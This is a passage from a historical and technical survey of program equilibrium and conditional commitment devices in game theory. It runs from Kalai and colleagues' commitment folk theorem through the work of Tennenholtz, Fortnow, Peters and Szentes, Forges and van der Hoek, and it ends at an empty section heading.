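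*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) later described the scope of this result more narrowly. The result applies to outcomes reached without randomising that the players prefer to some Nash equilibrium also reached without randomising. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, because both players prefer it to mutual defection. Matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomising, so the theorem does not cover it.

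The contracts also have to be visible. Kalai and colleagues cite Katz and Shapiro's 1985 argument that hidden delegation cannot really change the equilibrium of a game. But Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that even hidden delegation can change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

### Devices that respond to devices

Price promises can also be incompatible. If two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

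Kalai and colleagues avoided the problem by making each promise depend on the other shop's advertisement rather than on the price that shop ends up charging. An advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to go $50 below the other's posted price, both sell at $450. A newspaper could enforce this by accepting only advertisements that determine a price when paired with any other permitted advertisement.

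The general model works in the same way. Let *D*₁ be the set of devices available to Row and *D*₂ the set available to Column. A response function *R* assigns a pair of moves to every pair of devices:

*R*(*d*₁, *d*₂) = (Row's move, Column's move)

The players choose their devices simultaneously, *R* determines their moves, and they get the payoffs for those moves in the base game. Any function *R* will do, so the definition is not circular. Nigel Howard needed an endless hierarchy of reactions to avoid circularity, but here a single level is enough. Wärneryd's contradiction does not arise either, because *D*₁ and *D*₂ need not contain a device for every possible way of responding.

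Programs fit this model, with *R* given by what two programs do when they read each other, but a device does not need a text. J. V. Howard had to show that a program can recognise its own copies, whereas a response function can simply specify "cooperate" where a device meets its own kind. This makes the model simpler, but it does not explain how devices recognise each other. Kalai and colleagues called their devices mathematical constructs that might not be "natural" in real life. They also left open whether an outsider has to supply the devices or the players could develop them themselves.

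*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a draft from 2007, compares the model to John Harsanyi's 1967 treatment of what players believe about each other. Harsanyi gave each player a "type", which made it unnecessary to list an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Others worked out that full hierarchy only in 1985. For commitments, Nigel Howard's hierarchy came first, more than thirty years before the simple model.

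### Flexible and tough lawyers

Kalai and colleagues wanted players to be free to ignore the devices and play the original game. They called a set of devices voluntary if it gives each player a neutral device for every move, with two properties:

1. The neutral device makes that move whatever device the opponent has chosen.
2. The opponent's devices respond in the same way to all of the player's neutral devices.

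An opponent's device may therefore react to a player's refusal to commit, but not to the move the player intends to make. Without the second condition, a player who refused to commit in matching pennies would always lose, because the opponent's device could base its choice on the player's coin. Danielson's constrained maximiser violates this condition, since it cooperates with a player who always cooperates and defects against one who always defects.

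In the main example, a divorcing couple play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive. Each may hire a lawyer or go without one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the choices lead to these results:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperates | No lawyer, aggressive |
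|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In every column, Row does at least as well with the flexible lawyer as with any other choice, and does better when the other player also hires one. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, and if both players do it, each gets 2. It is also an equilibrium for both to hire tough lawyers and get 1 each, but neither player has a good reason to hire a tough lawyer.

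The flexible lawyer behaves like the self-recognising program, but it recognises its counterpart by type rather than by text. J. V. Howard's program is not weakly dominant among all programs, because another program might cooperate only with its own copies. Similarly, a flexible lawyer would not be weakly dominant if there were two kinds, each cooperating only with its own kind. The best choice would then depend on which kind the other spouse had hired.

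### Fight or relinquish

The lawyers have an easy task because mutual cooperation is a single pair of moves. Kalai and colleagues gave another game, in which no single pair of moves is good enough for both players:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better whatever the other player does, and a player who fights gets at least 2. The threat point is therefore 2 for each player. The players could average 5 each by using a shared coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes. In a repeated game they could take turns, but here they play only once.

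Private coins are a poor substitute. If each player fights with probability *q*, independently of the other, each gets 2 when both fight and 10 when only that player fights. The average is

2*q*² + 10*q*(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 8*q*²

This is largest at *q* = 5/8, where each player gets 3⅛. There, both players fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time, so they reach a good outcome in fewer than half of all games. If they fight with different probabilities, their payoffs are unequal. The best equal payoff under Tennenholtz's theorem is therefore 3⅛, compared with 5 with a shared lottery.

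A mediator who sends private advice would not be enough either. Robert Aumann had studied this arrangement in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. In this game a player advised to relinquish would fight anyway, because fighting is always better and does not affect the other player's move. The only correlated equilibrium gives both players 2. A commitment device can do more because a player who changes devices may also change the opponent's move.

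A second game adds a different difficulty. One player is a trend setter and the other a copier, and each can fight in either of two styles:

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The trend setter wants their styles to differ, and the copier wants them to match. Each has to choose a style at random to hold the other player down to 2, but Kalai and colleagues' devices do not randomise. Although a player can toss a coin before choosing a device, the opponent's device might then respond to the result by picking the better style against it.

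Kalai and colleagues also used the figure 3⅛ for this second game, where it is slightly too low. If the trend setter fights in style A with probability 0.67, the copier fights in style A with probability 0.59, and both otherwise relinquish, the trend setter gets about 3.14 and the copier about 3.13. The comparison still holds because both figures are far below 5.

### A lottery that neither player controls

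The theorem states that every two-player game with finitely many moves has a voluntary set of devices whose equilibria can yield the payoffs of any correlated strategy that is individually rational for both players. The same set works for all such strategies, so nobody has to design a new one for each agreement. Its construction depends only on the players' possible moves, not on their payoffs.

In the proof, each player submits a device with three parts:

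- *x*, the name of a correlated strategy, or a special symbol that means "no commitment"
- *r*, a number between 0 and 1
- *s*, a fallback move

If both players name the same correlated strategy *x*, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. That fraction selects a pair of moves with the probabilities that *x* prescribes. If the names differ or either player declines to commit, both make their fallback moves.

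In the fight-or-relinquish game, suppose *x* is the fair lottery. Row fights and Column relinquishes if the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is at most one half, and the reverse happens if it is larger. If Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so Row fights.

In equilibrium, both players name the fair lottery and choose their numbers at random, with every number equally likely. Row can't do better by choosing a particular number, because adding a fixed number to Column's random one and dropping the whole-number part still leaves every result equally likely. Row therefore gets 5 on average with any number. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. Kalai and colleagues took the technique from Manuel Blum's 1983 method for tossing a coin by telephone and from work by Aumann and Michael Maschler.

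Row could also name a different correlated strategy or refuse to commit, but both players would then use their fallback moves. Column's fallback is to fight, so Row would get at most 2. In the game with two styles, each player picks a style for the fallback at random before submitting the device. In the general proof, each player likewise draws the fallback move from the mixed strategy that holds the other to the threat point, and an individually rational agreement gives both players at least their threat-point payoffs.

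This works because no device in the set can look at the opponent's number or fallback move before settling its own. Such a device could choose *r* so that its owner always fights, or read the copier's style and choose the other style. Kalai and colleagues left these devices out to keep the proof simple. They suggested an alternative in which players choose devices that punish any opponent who looks.

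Programs that read the opponent's whole text cannot use this lottery without further protection, because the opponent can read any number written in the text. Tennenholtz's programs cannot use it either. They only compare whole texts, so they cannot distinguish a partner who holds a different random number from a player who has broken the agreement.

Devices reach more payoffs than Tennenholtz's programs, even though his programs can output mixed strategies and the devices can output only definite moves. Kalai and colleagues explained that Tennenholtz considered only equilibria in which each player submits one particular program. In their model, players randomise over devices, which lets two devices produce a correlated result that neither could produce alone.

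### Sealed envelopes and identical contracts

Kalai and colleagues also described a contract that uses the same lottery. Two parents dispute custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the insisting parent gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, neither gets anything. Each parent signs the contract and submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first parent insists and the second yields. If they differ, the roles are reversed. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other parent submits.

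The envelopes could even be transparent if each parent submitted a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Kalai and colleagues relied on the usual cryptographic assumption that nobody else can work out how many prime factors such a number has. The parent who made the number can easily reveal the factors once both have signed.

In all these arrangements the players must name exactly the same agreement. If Row's device names a 50-50 lottery and Column's names a 51-49 lottery, both players fall back on fighting and get 2. J. V. Howard's programs had a similar problem, since an extra space in one of them ruined cooperation. Kalai and colleagues compared the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They expected that the parties would usually manage this if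 they could talk beforehand, even if nothing they said was binding. The 2007 draft also suggested a default lottery, such as the one with the highest total payoff, which players could accept without describing it.

The proof needs infinitely many devices. A finite set is enough if the probabilities are all multiples of 1/*n* for some fixed *n*, and *n* = 2 is enough for the fair lottery. But no finite set yields every individually rational payoff in the fight-or-relinquish game. The efficient agreements run from 8 for Row and 2 for Column to 2 for Row and 8 for Column, and along this line one player's gain is the other's loss. Each group of devices that the players might randomise over can produce only one equilibrium payoff on the line, just as a zero-sum game has only one value. A finite set of devices contains only finitely many such groups, so it can't produce all of the infinitely many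 payoffs on the line.

Like other folk theorems, this one allows bad outcomes. In the fight-or-relinquish game, for example, two players who both refuse to commit are in equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 each. Kalai and colleagues noted that it might be better to design devices that lead only to efficient or fair results. Xiong later proved in *Commitment Design* (2018) that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency.

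The 2010 article sketches two extensions. With more than two players, those who punish a deviator can use a joint lottery to correlate their moves. This allows harsher punishments, which make more agreements possible.

The other extension concerns private information, which Forges later treated in full in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). Kalai and colleagues gave the example of a treasure that lies in one of three places with equal probability. One player lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is where they live. They must meet at the treasure to dig it up, but they cannot talk. Without commitment devices, they can succeed at most two times out of three.

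Suppose instead that each player has two devices. The stubborn device keeps its player at home. The flexible device sends its player to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible. If players choose the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet in the right place, because each player's choice of device conveys whether the treasure is at that player's home, as a message would.

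### Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediators

Tennenholtz had meanwhile moved in a similar direction. He remarked in his 2004 paper that the computer running the players' programs could be viewed as a mediator, though he thought programs that reason about each other were a distinct idea. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) then studied mediators directly. Their mediator is a reliable party that offers to play on the players' behalf and follows a rule announced in advance. Players are free to decline the offer and make their own moves.

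In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both accept, and to defect for a player who accepts alone. If both accept, each gets 2, and a player who declines gets at most 1. The mediator does what two flexible lawyers do. Using it is also voluntary in much the same sense, because a player who declines does not have to tell the mediator which move to expect. A mediator can also toss a coin, so two players who accept could each get 5 in the fight-or-relinquish game.

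Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in groups of players who leave an agreement together. In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group can change its behaviour so that all its members benefit. In the example of the three programmers, each one who opens their disk space loses one point and gives one point to each of the others. A mediator promises to open all three disks if everyone accepts, and to open none if anyone refuses. When all three accept, each gets one point.

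If two of them leave together, the third disk stays closed. When one of the pair opens a disk, the other receives whatever the first gives up, so their payoffs always add up to 0 and they cannot both get more than 1. The three cannot all do better by leaving together, because their payoffs never add up to more than 3. The agreement is therefore a strong mediated equilibrium.

Monderer and Tennenholtz published a full version, *Strong mediated equilibrium*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2009. Other papers built on the model. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, compared mediators that have different amounts of information about the players. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside learning agents to maximise the agents' total welfare while giving them reasons to accept its help.

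### The footnote on McAfee

Kalai and coauthors first presented their work in 2004, at conferences in Marseilles and Stony Brook, under the title "Meta-Games and Program Equilibrium". The title refers to the two theories they started from, Nigel Howard's and Tennenholtz's, so they evidently knew of Tennenholtz's paper by the year it was published. Ehud Kalai was well placed to hear of it early because, according to his Northwestern University page, he was the founding editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*, which published it.

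The paper then went through at least three written versions, and the acknowledgements changed each time:

| Version | Nigel Howard | Tennenholtz (2004) | Monderer and Tennenholtz | McAfee | J. V. Howard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency", 2007 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| "A Commitment Folk Theorem", draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in its introduction |
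| "A commitment folk theorem", 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The draft in the middle row, *A Commitment Folk Theorem* by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007), has the same date as the first, 11 April 2007. The authors probably forgot to change it, because the draft has a new title and a new introduction that is much closer to the published one. In a note to the draft, they say they learned of Monderer and Tennenholtz's findings after writing the paper, and they call those findings independent. This is plausible, since the talks of 2004 came two years before Monderer and Tennenholtz's paper. In the published version of the note, they add that the other paper deals with strong equilibria and does not aim at a folk theorem.

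The same draft has a footnote to the sentence that introduces program equilibrium: "See McAfee (1984) for an earlier treatment of such concepts." At least one of the four authors therefore knew before publication that McAfee had anticipated Tennenholtz by twenty years. The journal received the article in March 2009 and published it in 2010 without the footnote and without McAfee in the list of references.

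The article doesn't explain the omission. Kalai and his coauthors rewrote the paragraph on Tennenholtz for publication and may have lost the footnote in the process, or they may have preferred not to cite a manuscript that readers could not easily obtain. It is also unclear how they heard of McAfee. J. V. Howard's paper and Rubinstein's book both mention him, but a reader of either would also have come across J. V. Howard. They may have learned of the manuscript from a colleague or from McAfee himself.

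The published article cites Nigel Howard's 1971 book for metagames but does not mention J. V. Howard. Economists who relied on the article would have thought that program equilibrium began with Tennenholtz. Celik and Peters give this account in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*. They credit Tennenholtz with making precise the idea of contracts that depend on one another, and describe the commitment devices of 2010 as a use of that idea.

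## Unrestricted programs and self-referring contracts, 2008 to 2013

Tennenholtz prevented programs from simulating each other endlessly by restricting them to a language without loops. Kalai and coauthors avoided the problem by specifying which commitment devices players could use. In 2008, researchers tried to do without such restrictions in two papers. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist at Northwestern University, allowed any program but discounted players' payoffs according to the computing time used. The economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes allowed any contract that a player can write as a formula of arithmetic.

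### Paying for computing time

Fortnow first presented his idea at a conference in 2008, as a proposal about computational complexity rather than games. Complexity theorists usually treat time as a hard limit, so an answer might count as a success after 60 minutes and a failure after 61. In *Discounted Time* (2008), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, he suggested discounting the value of an answer instead, as economists discount future income. Each step of computation multiplies the value by a factor δ slightly below 1. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², the figure he had in mind, an answer that takes a billion steps loses 0.1% of its value, and one that takes a trillion steps loses 63%.

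By December he had applied the idea to program games. Players may submit any program, and each program receives both texts. The payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ in the base game are never negative. If Row's program takes *s* steps and Column's takes *t*, Fortnow gives the players these payoffs:

| Row's program | Column's program | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays *a* | Plays *b* | δˢ × *u*₁(*a*, *b*) | δᵗ × *u*₂(*a*, *b*) |
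| Plays *a* | Never chooses a move | δˢ × the most that *a* can earn | 0 |
| Never chooses a move | Plays *b* | 0 | δᵗ × the most that *b* can earn |
| Never chooses a move | Never chooses a move | 0 | 0 |

Fortnow's rules allow two programs to simulate each other forever, but both players then get nothing. Rubinstein had given such players a default move, which could make endless simulation a good plan. If only one program stops, its player gets the best payoff that program's move could have earned, because Fortnow did not want one player to suffer for the other's slow program.

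### Simulate and punish

Fortnow proved a folk theorem for correlated strategies. If an agreement gives both players more than a certain punishment payoff, some equilibrium gives them their agreed payoffs to within any chosen margin of error, provided δ is close enough to 1 for that margin.

The programs are easiest to follow in the fight-or-relinquish game of Kalai and coauthors. Each player gets 2 if both fight, a player who fights alone gets 10, and all other payoffs are 0. The players want a fair lottery to decide who fights alone, which would give each of them 5 on average. Each player tosses a coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, into an agreed program. Row's program then does the following:

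1. Compare Column's text with the text agreed for Column, ignoring the random digit.
2. If the texts match, compare Column's digit with Row's. Fight if they are equal and relinquish if they differ.
3. If the texts do not match, run Column's program on the two submitted texts. If it produces a move, play whatever gives Column the lowest payoff against that move.

Column's program does the opposite, relinquishing if the digits are equal and fighting if they differ. Computer scientists call this way of combining digits exclusive-or. For other lotteries, the players use strings of *n* random digits and combine them position by position. The programs assign a pair of moves to each of the 2ⁿ equally likely results. With two digits, for example, Row could fight alone three times out of four.

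As in Kalai and coauthors' lottery, Column cannot change the odds by picking a digit instead of tossing a coin. Unlike the devices in that lottery, Fortnow's programs can look at the opponent's number. But a program that exploits Row's digit must differ from the agreed text in more than its own digit, and Row's program then punishes it.

If both players keep the agreement and each program takes 1,000 steps, each player gets 4.999999995. If Column instead submits a program that always fights, Row's program runs it and fights back, so Column gets 2. If Column's program tries to simulate Row's to the end, neither program stops and both players get nothing.

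Row's program chooses the punishment after working out the deviator's move. A deviating Column can therefore get at most

*w*₂ = max over Column's moves *b* of (min over Row's moves *a* of *u*₂(*a*, *b*)).

The threat point has these two operations in the opposite order, because there the deviator replies to the punishment. Fortnow calls his punishment value the "pure minimax". In his working paper's formulas he mixes up the two players' payoffs and the order of the operations, but the programs in the proof limit a deviator's payoff to *w*. Choosing at random among several programs does not help Column, because Row's program reads whichever one Column submits.

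In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *w* equals the threat point of 1. In matching pennies, if the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the threat point is 1/2 but *w* is 0, since Row's program can work out Column's move in advance and beat it. The players can therefore be in equilibrium even if Row wins about 99 games in 100, because Column would lose every game by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz's theorem, by contrast, guarantees Column at least half the games. Fortnow's unrestricted programs make more agreements possible partly because they allow harsher punishments.

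### When time costs destroy an agreement

Fortnow's theorem also requires what he calls a non-empty interior: the players must be able to get strictly more than their punishment payoffs. He showed why with this game:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players use a fair lottery between the top left and bottom right cells, which gives Row an average payoff of 1 and Column an average payoff of 3. Row can never get more than 1, and playing up guarantees that payoff. If computing time didn't matter, Row would have no reason to leave the agreement. But comparing texts takes time, so Row does slightly better with a program that plays up at once.

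Row will therefore use only programs that choose a move immediately. Some of them must play up, or Column would never get more than 1. Column then gains by always playing left, which is better than right if Row plays up and just as good if Row plays down. Row's only good reply is to play up, so the players end in the top left cell and cannot get payoffs close to 1 and 3.

Fortnow's formal condition is that each player gets more than the punishment payoff in some outcome. This is slightly too weak for his proof, which needs a single agreement that gives both players more than their punishment payoffs.

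### The largest integer

Some games with infinitely many moves have no Nash equilibrium. In Fortnow's example, each player names a whole number. Whoever names the larger number wins $100, and the players split the money if their numbers are equal. Even if a player chooses at random, the opponent can name a number large enough to win almost every time, so at least one player can always gain by changing strategy.

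With programs, the players can agree to name 1 and take $50 each, minus a tiny amount for computing. Each program checks the opponent's text and names 1 if it matches the agreed text. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, waits for a number and names that number plus one. A player who deviates therefore gets nothing, because their program either names the smaller number or never names one.

Discounting leads to a much worse result when the players cannot read each other's programs. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) studied this version of the game, with payoffs still discounted over time. It also has an equilibrium, of a kind they defined for players whose discounting becomes ever weaker, but in it both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that their payoffs shrink to almost nothing.

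Fortnow and Santhanam also let players have different discount rates. They explained that a player with a faster computer is in effect more patient, since the same number of steps takes less time. J. V. Howard had asked in 1988 what happens when some programs run on faster computers, but he gave every program a fixed time limit. With discounting, a program that needs slightly longer loses only a little of its payoff.

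Reducing payoffs for time spent computing can also rule out perfect play. Fortnow considered a game of chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If no quick method of playing perfectly exists, a player who searched every possible continuation would get less than one who resigned immediately. He expected equilibrium players to search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, as people and chess programs do, but he did not prove this.

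### The question about Kleene's theorem

Fortnow ended his paper with several open questions, including whether the recursion theorem could "eliminate the need for each program to have its own code as input". J. V. Howard's BASIC program did not need that input, and Nakayama had used the theorem to avoid it in 1999.

Fortnow's programs do more with their own text than Howard's did. Each has to run a deviator's program on both texts, and it must also contain a description of the text agreed for the other player. But the recursion theorem lets a program obtain its whole text and use it in any computation, and Smullyan's version covers two programs that refer to each other. Reconstructing the texts takes a fixed number of steps, so the resulting loss in payoff is negligible if δ is close enough to 1. The answer to Fortnow's question is therefore yes, at least for the programs in his folk theorem.

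He presented the paper at a conference at Stanford in July 2009, according to the proceedings listing. In his working paper, he calls Tennenholtz's article "seminal" and credits it with the first model of program equilibrium. He also discusses work by Kalai and coauthors and an early draft by Peters and Szentes, and thanks Ehud Kalai and Szentes for their insights.

Fortnow might still have come across McAfee's name. He cites the manuscript by Kalai and coauthors under its second title, "A commitment folk theorem", and the surviving draft with that title contains the footnote on McAfee. Fortnow may have used another version or ignored a footnote to a hard-to-find article.

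### Laws that refer to each other

*Econometrica* published Peters and Szentes's *Definable and Contractible Contracts* in January 2012, more than three years after Fortnow cited a draft. Peters and Szentes wanted to know how much people can achieve with contracts that refer to each other, and whether they can achieve as much as they would if a trusted outsider, whom economists call a mechanism designer, coordinated them.

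A working-paper version of Peters and Szentes (2009) opens with an example from tax law. Pennsylvania does not tax the wages of people who live in another state if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Suppose two states would both benefit from exempting each other's residents, but each would prefer to have its own residents exempted without reciprocating. If State B exempts State A's residents unconditionally, A has no reason to do the same. B therefore needs a reciprocal law like A's, and the natural definition of such a law is circular: it exempts residents of any state that has a reciprocal law.

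One solution is to put a contract called "reciprocal" on the list of permitted contracts and declare that two states with this contract exempt each other. Kalai and coauthors' flexible lawyers work in much this way. Peters and Szentes objected that this assumes the result it is meant to explain. A list chosen for its good results also cannot show which outcomes are impossible, because a different list might allow them. Peters and Szentes therefore fixed a general language before considering any particular game, and let players write any contract in that language.

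The language is that of ordinary arithmetic. Its formulas use whole numbers, variables, addition, multiplication and equality, along with "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". Every text in the language has a Gödel number, and so does every move. A contract for a player with *k* opponents is a formula with *k* + 1 variables:

φ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *b*)

The contract permits move *b* against opponents whose contracts have the numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₖ if the formula is true for those numbers. For example, with one opponent, the formula "*b* is 0 or 1, and there is a number *z* such that 2*z* = *a* + *b*" permits move 0 if the opponent's contract number is even and move 1 if it is odd.

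A reciprocal contract has to refer to its own number. Peters and Szentes achieved this with the trick behind Kleene's theorem, starting from a text with a blank, *x*:

*Cooperate if the other contract has the same number as the text you get by taking text number* x *and writing* x *in its blank. Otherwise defect.*

This text has its own Gödel number, say *k*. Writing *k* in the blank produces a contract that looks for the text obtained by writing *k* in the blank of text number *k*. That text is the contract itself.

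### What the contracts can enforce

In the game, players first submit contracts at the same time, and each contract limits its owner to certain moves. They then see the contracts and choose among the moves still open to them. Peters and Szentes proved that, when everyone knows everyone's payoffs and nobody randomises, contracts can support a combination of moves if and only if it gives every player at least their threat-point payoff, calculated without random moves.

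They extended the reciprocal contract to any number of players to show that these outcomes are possible. The contracts reward agreement and punish a lone deviator, much like Tennenholtz's programs, but their texts can differ because each contract identifies the agreed contract of every other player.

No other outcomes are possible, because any player can submit a contract that permits every move, see what the other contracts allow, and then choose the best reply. This always gives the player at least that threat point. Peters and Szentes noted that Tennenholtz's theorem did not rule out equilibria with lower payoffs.

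A player who leaves the agreement can choose a move last in this game, whereas Fortnow's punisher chooses last. The difference is greatest in matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0:

| Model | How the punishment works | A deviator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnow | The punisher replies to the deviator's move | 0 |
| Tennenholtz | The punisher tosses a fair coin | 1/2 |
| Peters and Szentes, without randomising | The deviator replies to the punisher's move | 1 |

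Only one player can win, so no outcome gives both players the payoff of 1 that Peters and Szentes's theorem requires. Peters and Szentes also explained how to extend the result to random moves. With random contracts, they could use Kalai and coauthors' lottery to reach correlated strategies, provided the probabilities are rational numbers.

### Formulas instead of programs

Peters and Szentes considered using programs and gave two reasons for preferring formulas. First, a program may run for ever, but a formula of arithmetic is always either true or false. Second, as Levine and Szentes had shown, no program can recognise every opponent that behaves as it does but has a different text. A formula can express the condition that two contracts behave identically, even if no computer can check it.

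The 2009 version overstates the second point. It describes a contract that cooperates with every contract equivalent to a given one, regardless of wording. No formula of arithmetic can do this for all contracts. Someone could write a contract that behaves like the given one if a certain arithmetical statement is true and always defects if it is false. Recognising every equivalent contract would therefore require telling true statements of arithmetic from false ones, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. A formula can, however, recognise every ordinary computer program that computes a given function.

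Their theorems do not depend on this claim, because the contracts in the proofs only compare Gödel numbers. A computer could carry out those contracts, but they are as brittle as J. V. Howard's program.

### What a contract gives away

Peters and Szentes were mainly interested in players with private information, and here contracts can do worse than a mechanism designer. In one of their examples, Row has one of two equally likely types and only Row knows which:

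| | Column plays *b*₁ | Column plays *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 plays *a*₁** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Type 1 plays *a*₂** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| **Type 2 plays *a*₁** | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Type 2 plays *a*₂** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would like to choose *a*₁ and *b*₁ if Row is type 1, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ if Row is type 2, so that both always get 3. A mechanism designer can arrange this by asking Row's type and then telling both players what to do. Row has no reason to lie, since lying would lower Row's payoff from 3 to 2. Both players accept the arrangement, because if either refuses, they play the original game, in which Row gets 1 and Column gets 2.5 on average.

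With contracts, Column's move has to depend on Row's type, so the two types of Row must submit different contracts. Column can exploit this by submitting a contract that permits both moves, reading Row's contract to learn the type, and then choosing. If Row is type 1 and punishes Column by playing *a*₁ with probability π, Column gets 4 − π from *b*₁ and 5π − 1 from *b*₂. The harshest punishment is π = 5/6, which still leaves Column with 19/6, or about 3.17. The same is true for type 2. Column gets only 3 under the agreement and so would deviate, which means contracts cannot support the agreement.

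In another example, each type of Row has a move that gives Column 0, and the agreement survives. An agreement can therefore survive even when contracts reveal information. The problem is that a player who has this information may be too hard to punish.

Peters and Szentes found exact conditions for an outcome to be possible. No type may gain by submitting the contract meant for another type, and no player may gain by submitting an entirely different contract. To check the second condition, it is enough to consider a single response by the others' contracts to each deviator. Those contracts could react differently to every possible deviation, but Peters and Szentes proved that a deviator can always write a contract that leaves open whichever moves the deviator wants and causes the others' contracts to respond in one fixed way. Contracts can do everything a mechanism designer can if the players'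 types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on that player's own type.

Peters and Szentes presented this as a contribution to economics, not computer science. Their 2009 paper credits Tennenholtz with programs that use other programs as data, and Kalai and coauthors with correlated strategies. It also cites articles by Anderlini (1990) and Canning (1992) for machines that refer to themselves and each other. Its reference list does not include J. V. Howard, McAfee or Rubinstein's book, although Anderlini's article cites Howard. Peters and Szentes, like Fortnow, cite the manuscript of Kalai and coauthors under the title of the draft that mentions McAfee.

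### Forges's commitments

Françoise Forges returned to commitment devices in 2013 and got a more favourable result for players with private information. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, she proved that conditional commitments can yield any feasible payoffs that meet two requirements. No player may gain by pretending to have different information, and each player must get at least a punishment payoff, given what that player already knows. A single fixed game of commitments is enough to reach all these payoffs.

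The difference probably comes from which contracts each game allows. Celik and Peters explain that Forges restricts them to avoid an infinite regress. She can therefore leave out contracts that exploit what the other players' choices reveal, whereas anyone in Peters and Szentes's game can write one. According to *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, her devices also cannot cooperate with different devices that would make the same decisions, because they react to the identity of the other devices.

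### Reasoning about behaviour

The computer scientists Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge tried to remove brittleness by replacing the test "is your program the same as mine?" with "will your program cooperate with mine?" No method can answer the second question for every pair of programs, so van der Hoek and colleagues used a much simpler language inspired by model checking, a technique for verifying that a system with finitely many states behaves as intended.

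A strategy in this language is a decision tree. Each branch has a condition about what the players have done, are doing or will do, and the player takes that branch only if the condition is true. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy needs one condition, and the player cooperates if it is true and defects otherwise. Van der Hoek and colleagues looked for coherent outcomes, which are combinations of moves that satisfy every player's conditions at once, instead of running the strategies one step at a time.

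Suppose Row and Column each cooperate if the other does. There are four outcomes to check:

| Row's move | Column's move | Does Row's condition hold? | Does Column's condition hold? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate | Defect | No | Yes | No |
| Defect | Cooperate | Yes | No | No |
| Defect | Defect | No | No | Yes |

If only one player cooperates, that player's condition has failed and the other's has been met, so both moves violate the contracts. Mutual cooperation satisfies both conditions, and neither player can end up cooperating with a defector. Rewording a condition without changing its meaning doesn't affect the result. If Column instead writes "cooperate unless Row does not cooperate", the table stays the same, although a program that compares texts would defect.

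But mutual defection is also coherent, so the old problem of the two imitators remains. Some pairs of strategies have no coherent outcome, and others have three or four. Van der Hoek and colleagues compared this to ordinary games, which can have several equilibria or none. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because players who have already submitted their strategies cannot choose between the coherent outcomes.

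They proved that exactly one coherent outcome exists if the players' decisions do not depend on each other in a circle. Two tit-for-tat players satisfy this condition in a repeated game, because each looks only at earlier rounds. In general, deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

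Coherence also does not depend on payoffs. If Row always cooperates and Column imitates Row, mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome, but Column would get 3 instead of 2 by switching to "always defect". Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore made recognition less brittle without proving a new folk theorem, and left players' preferences for later work.

### J. V. Howard returns

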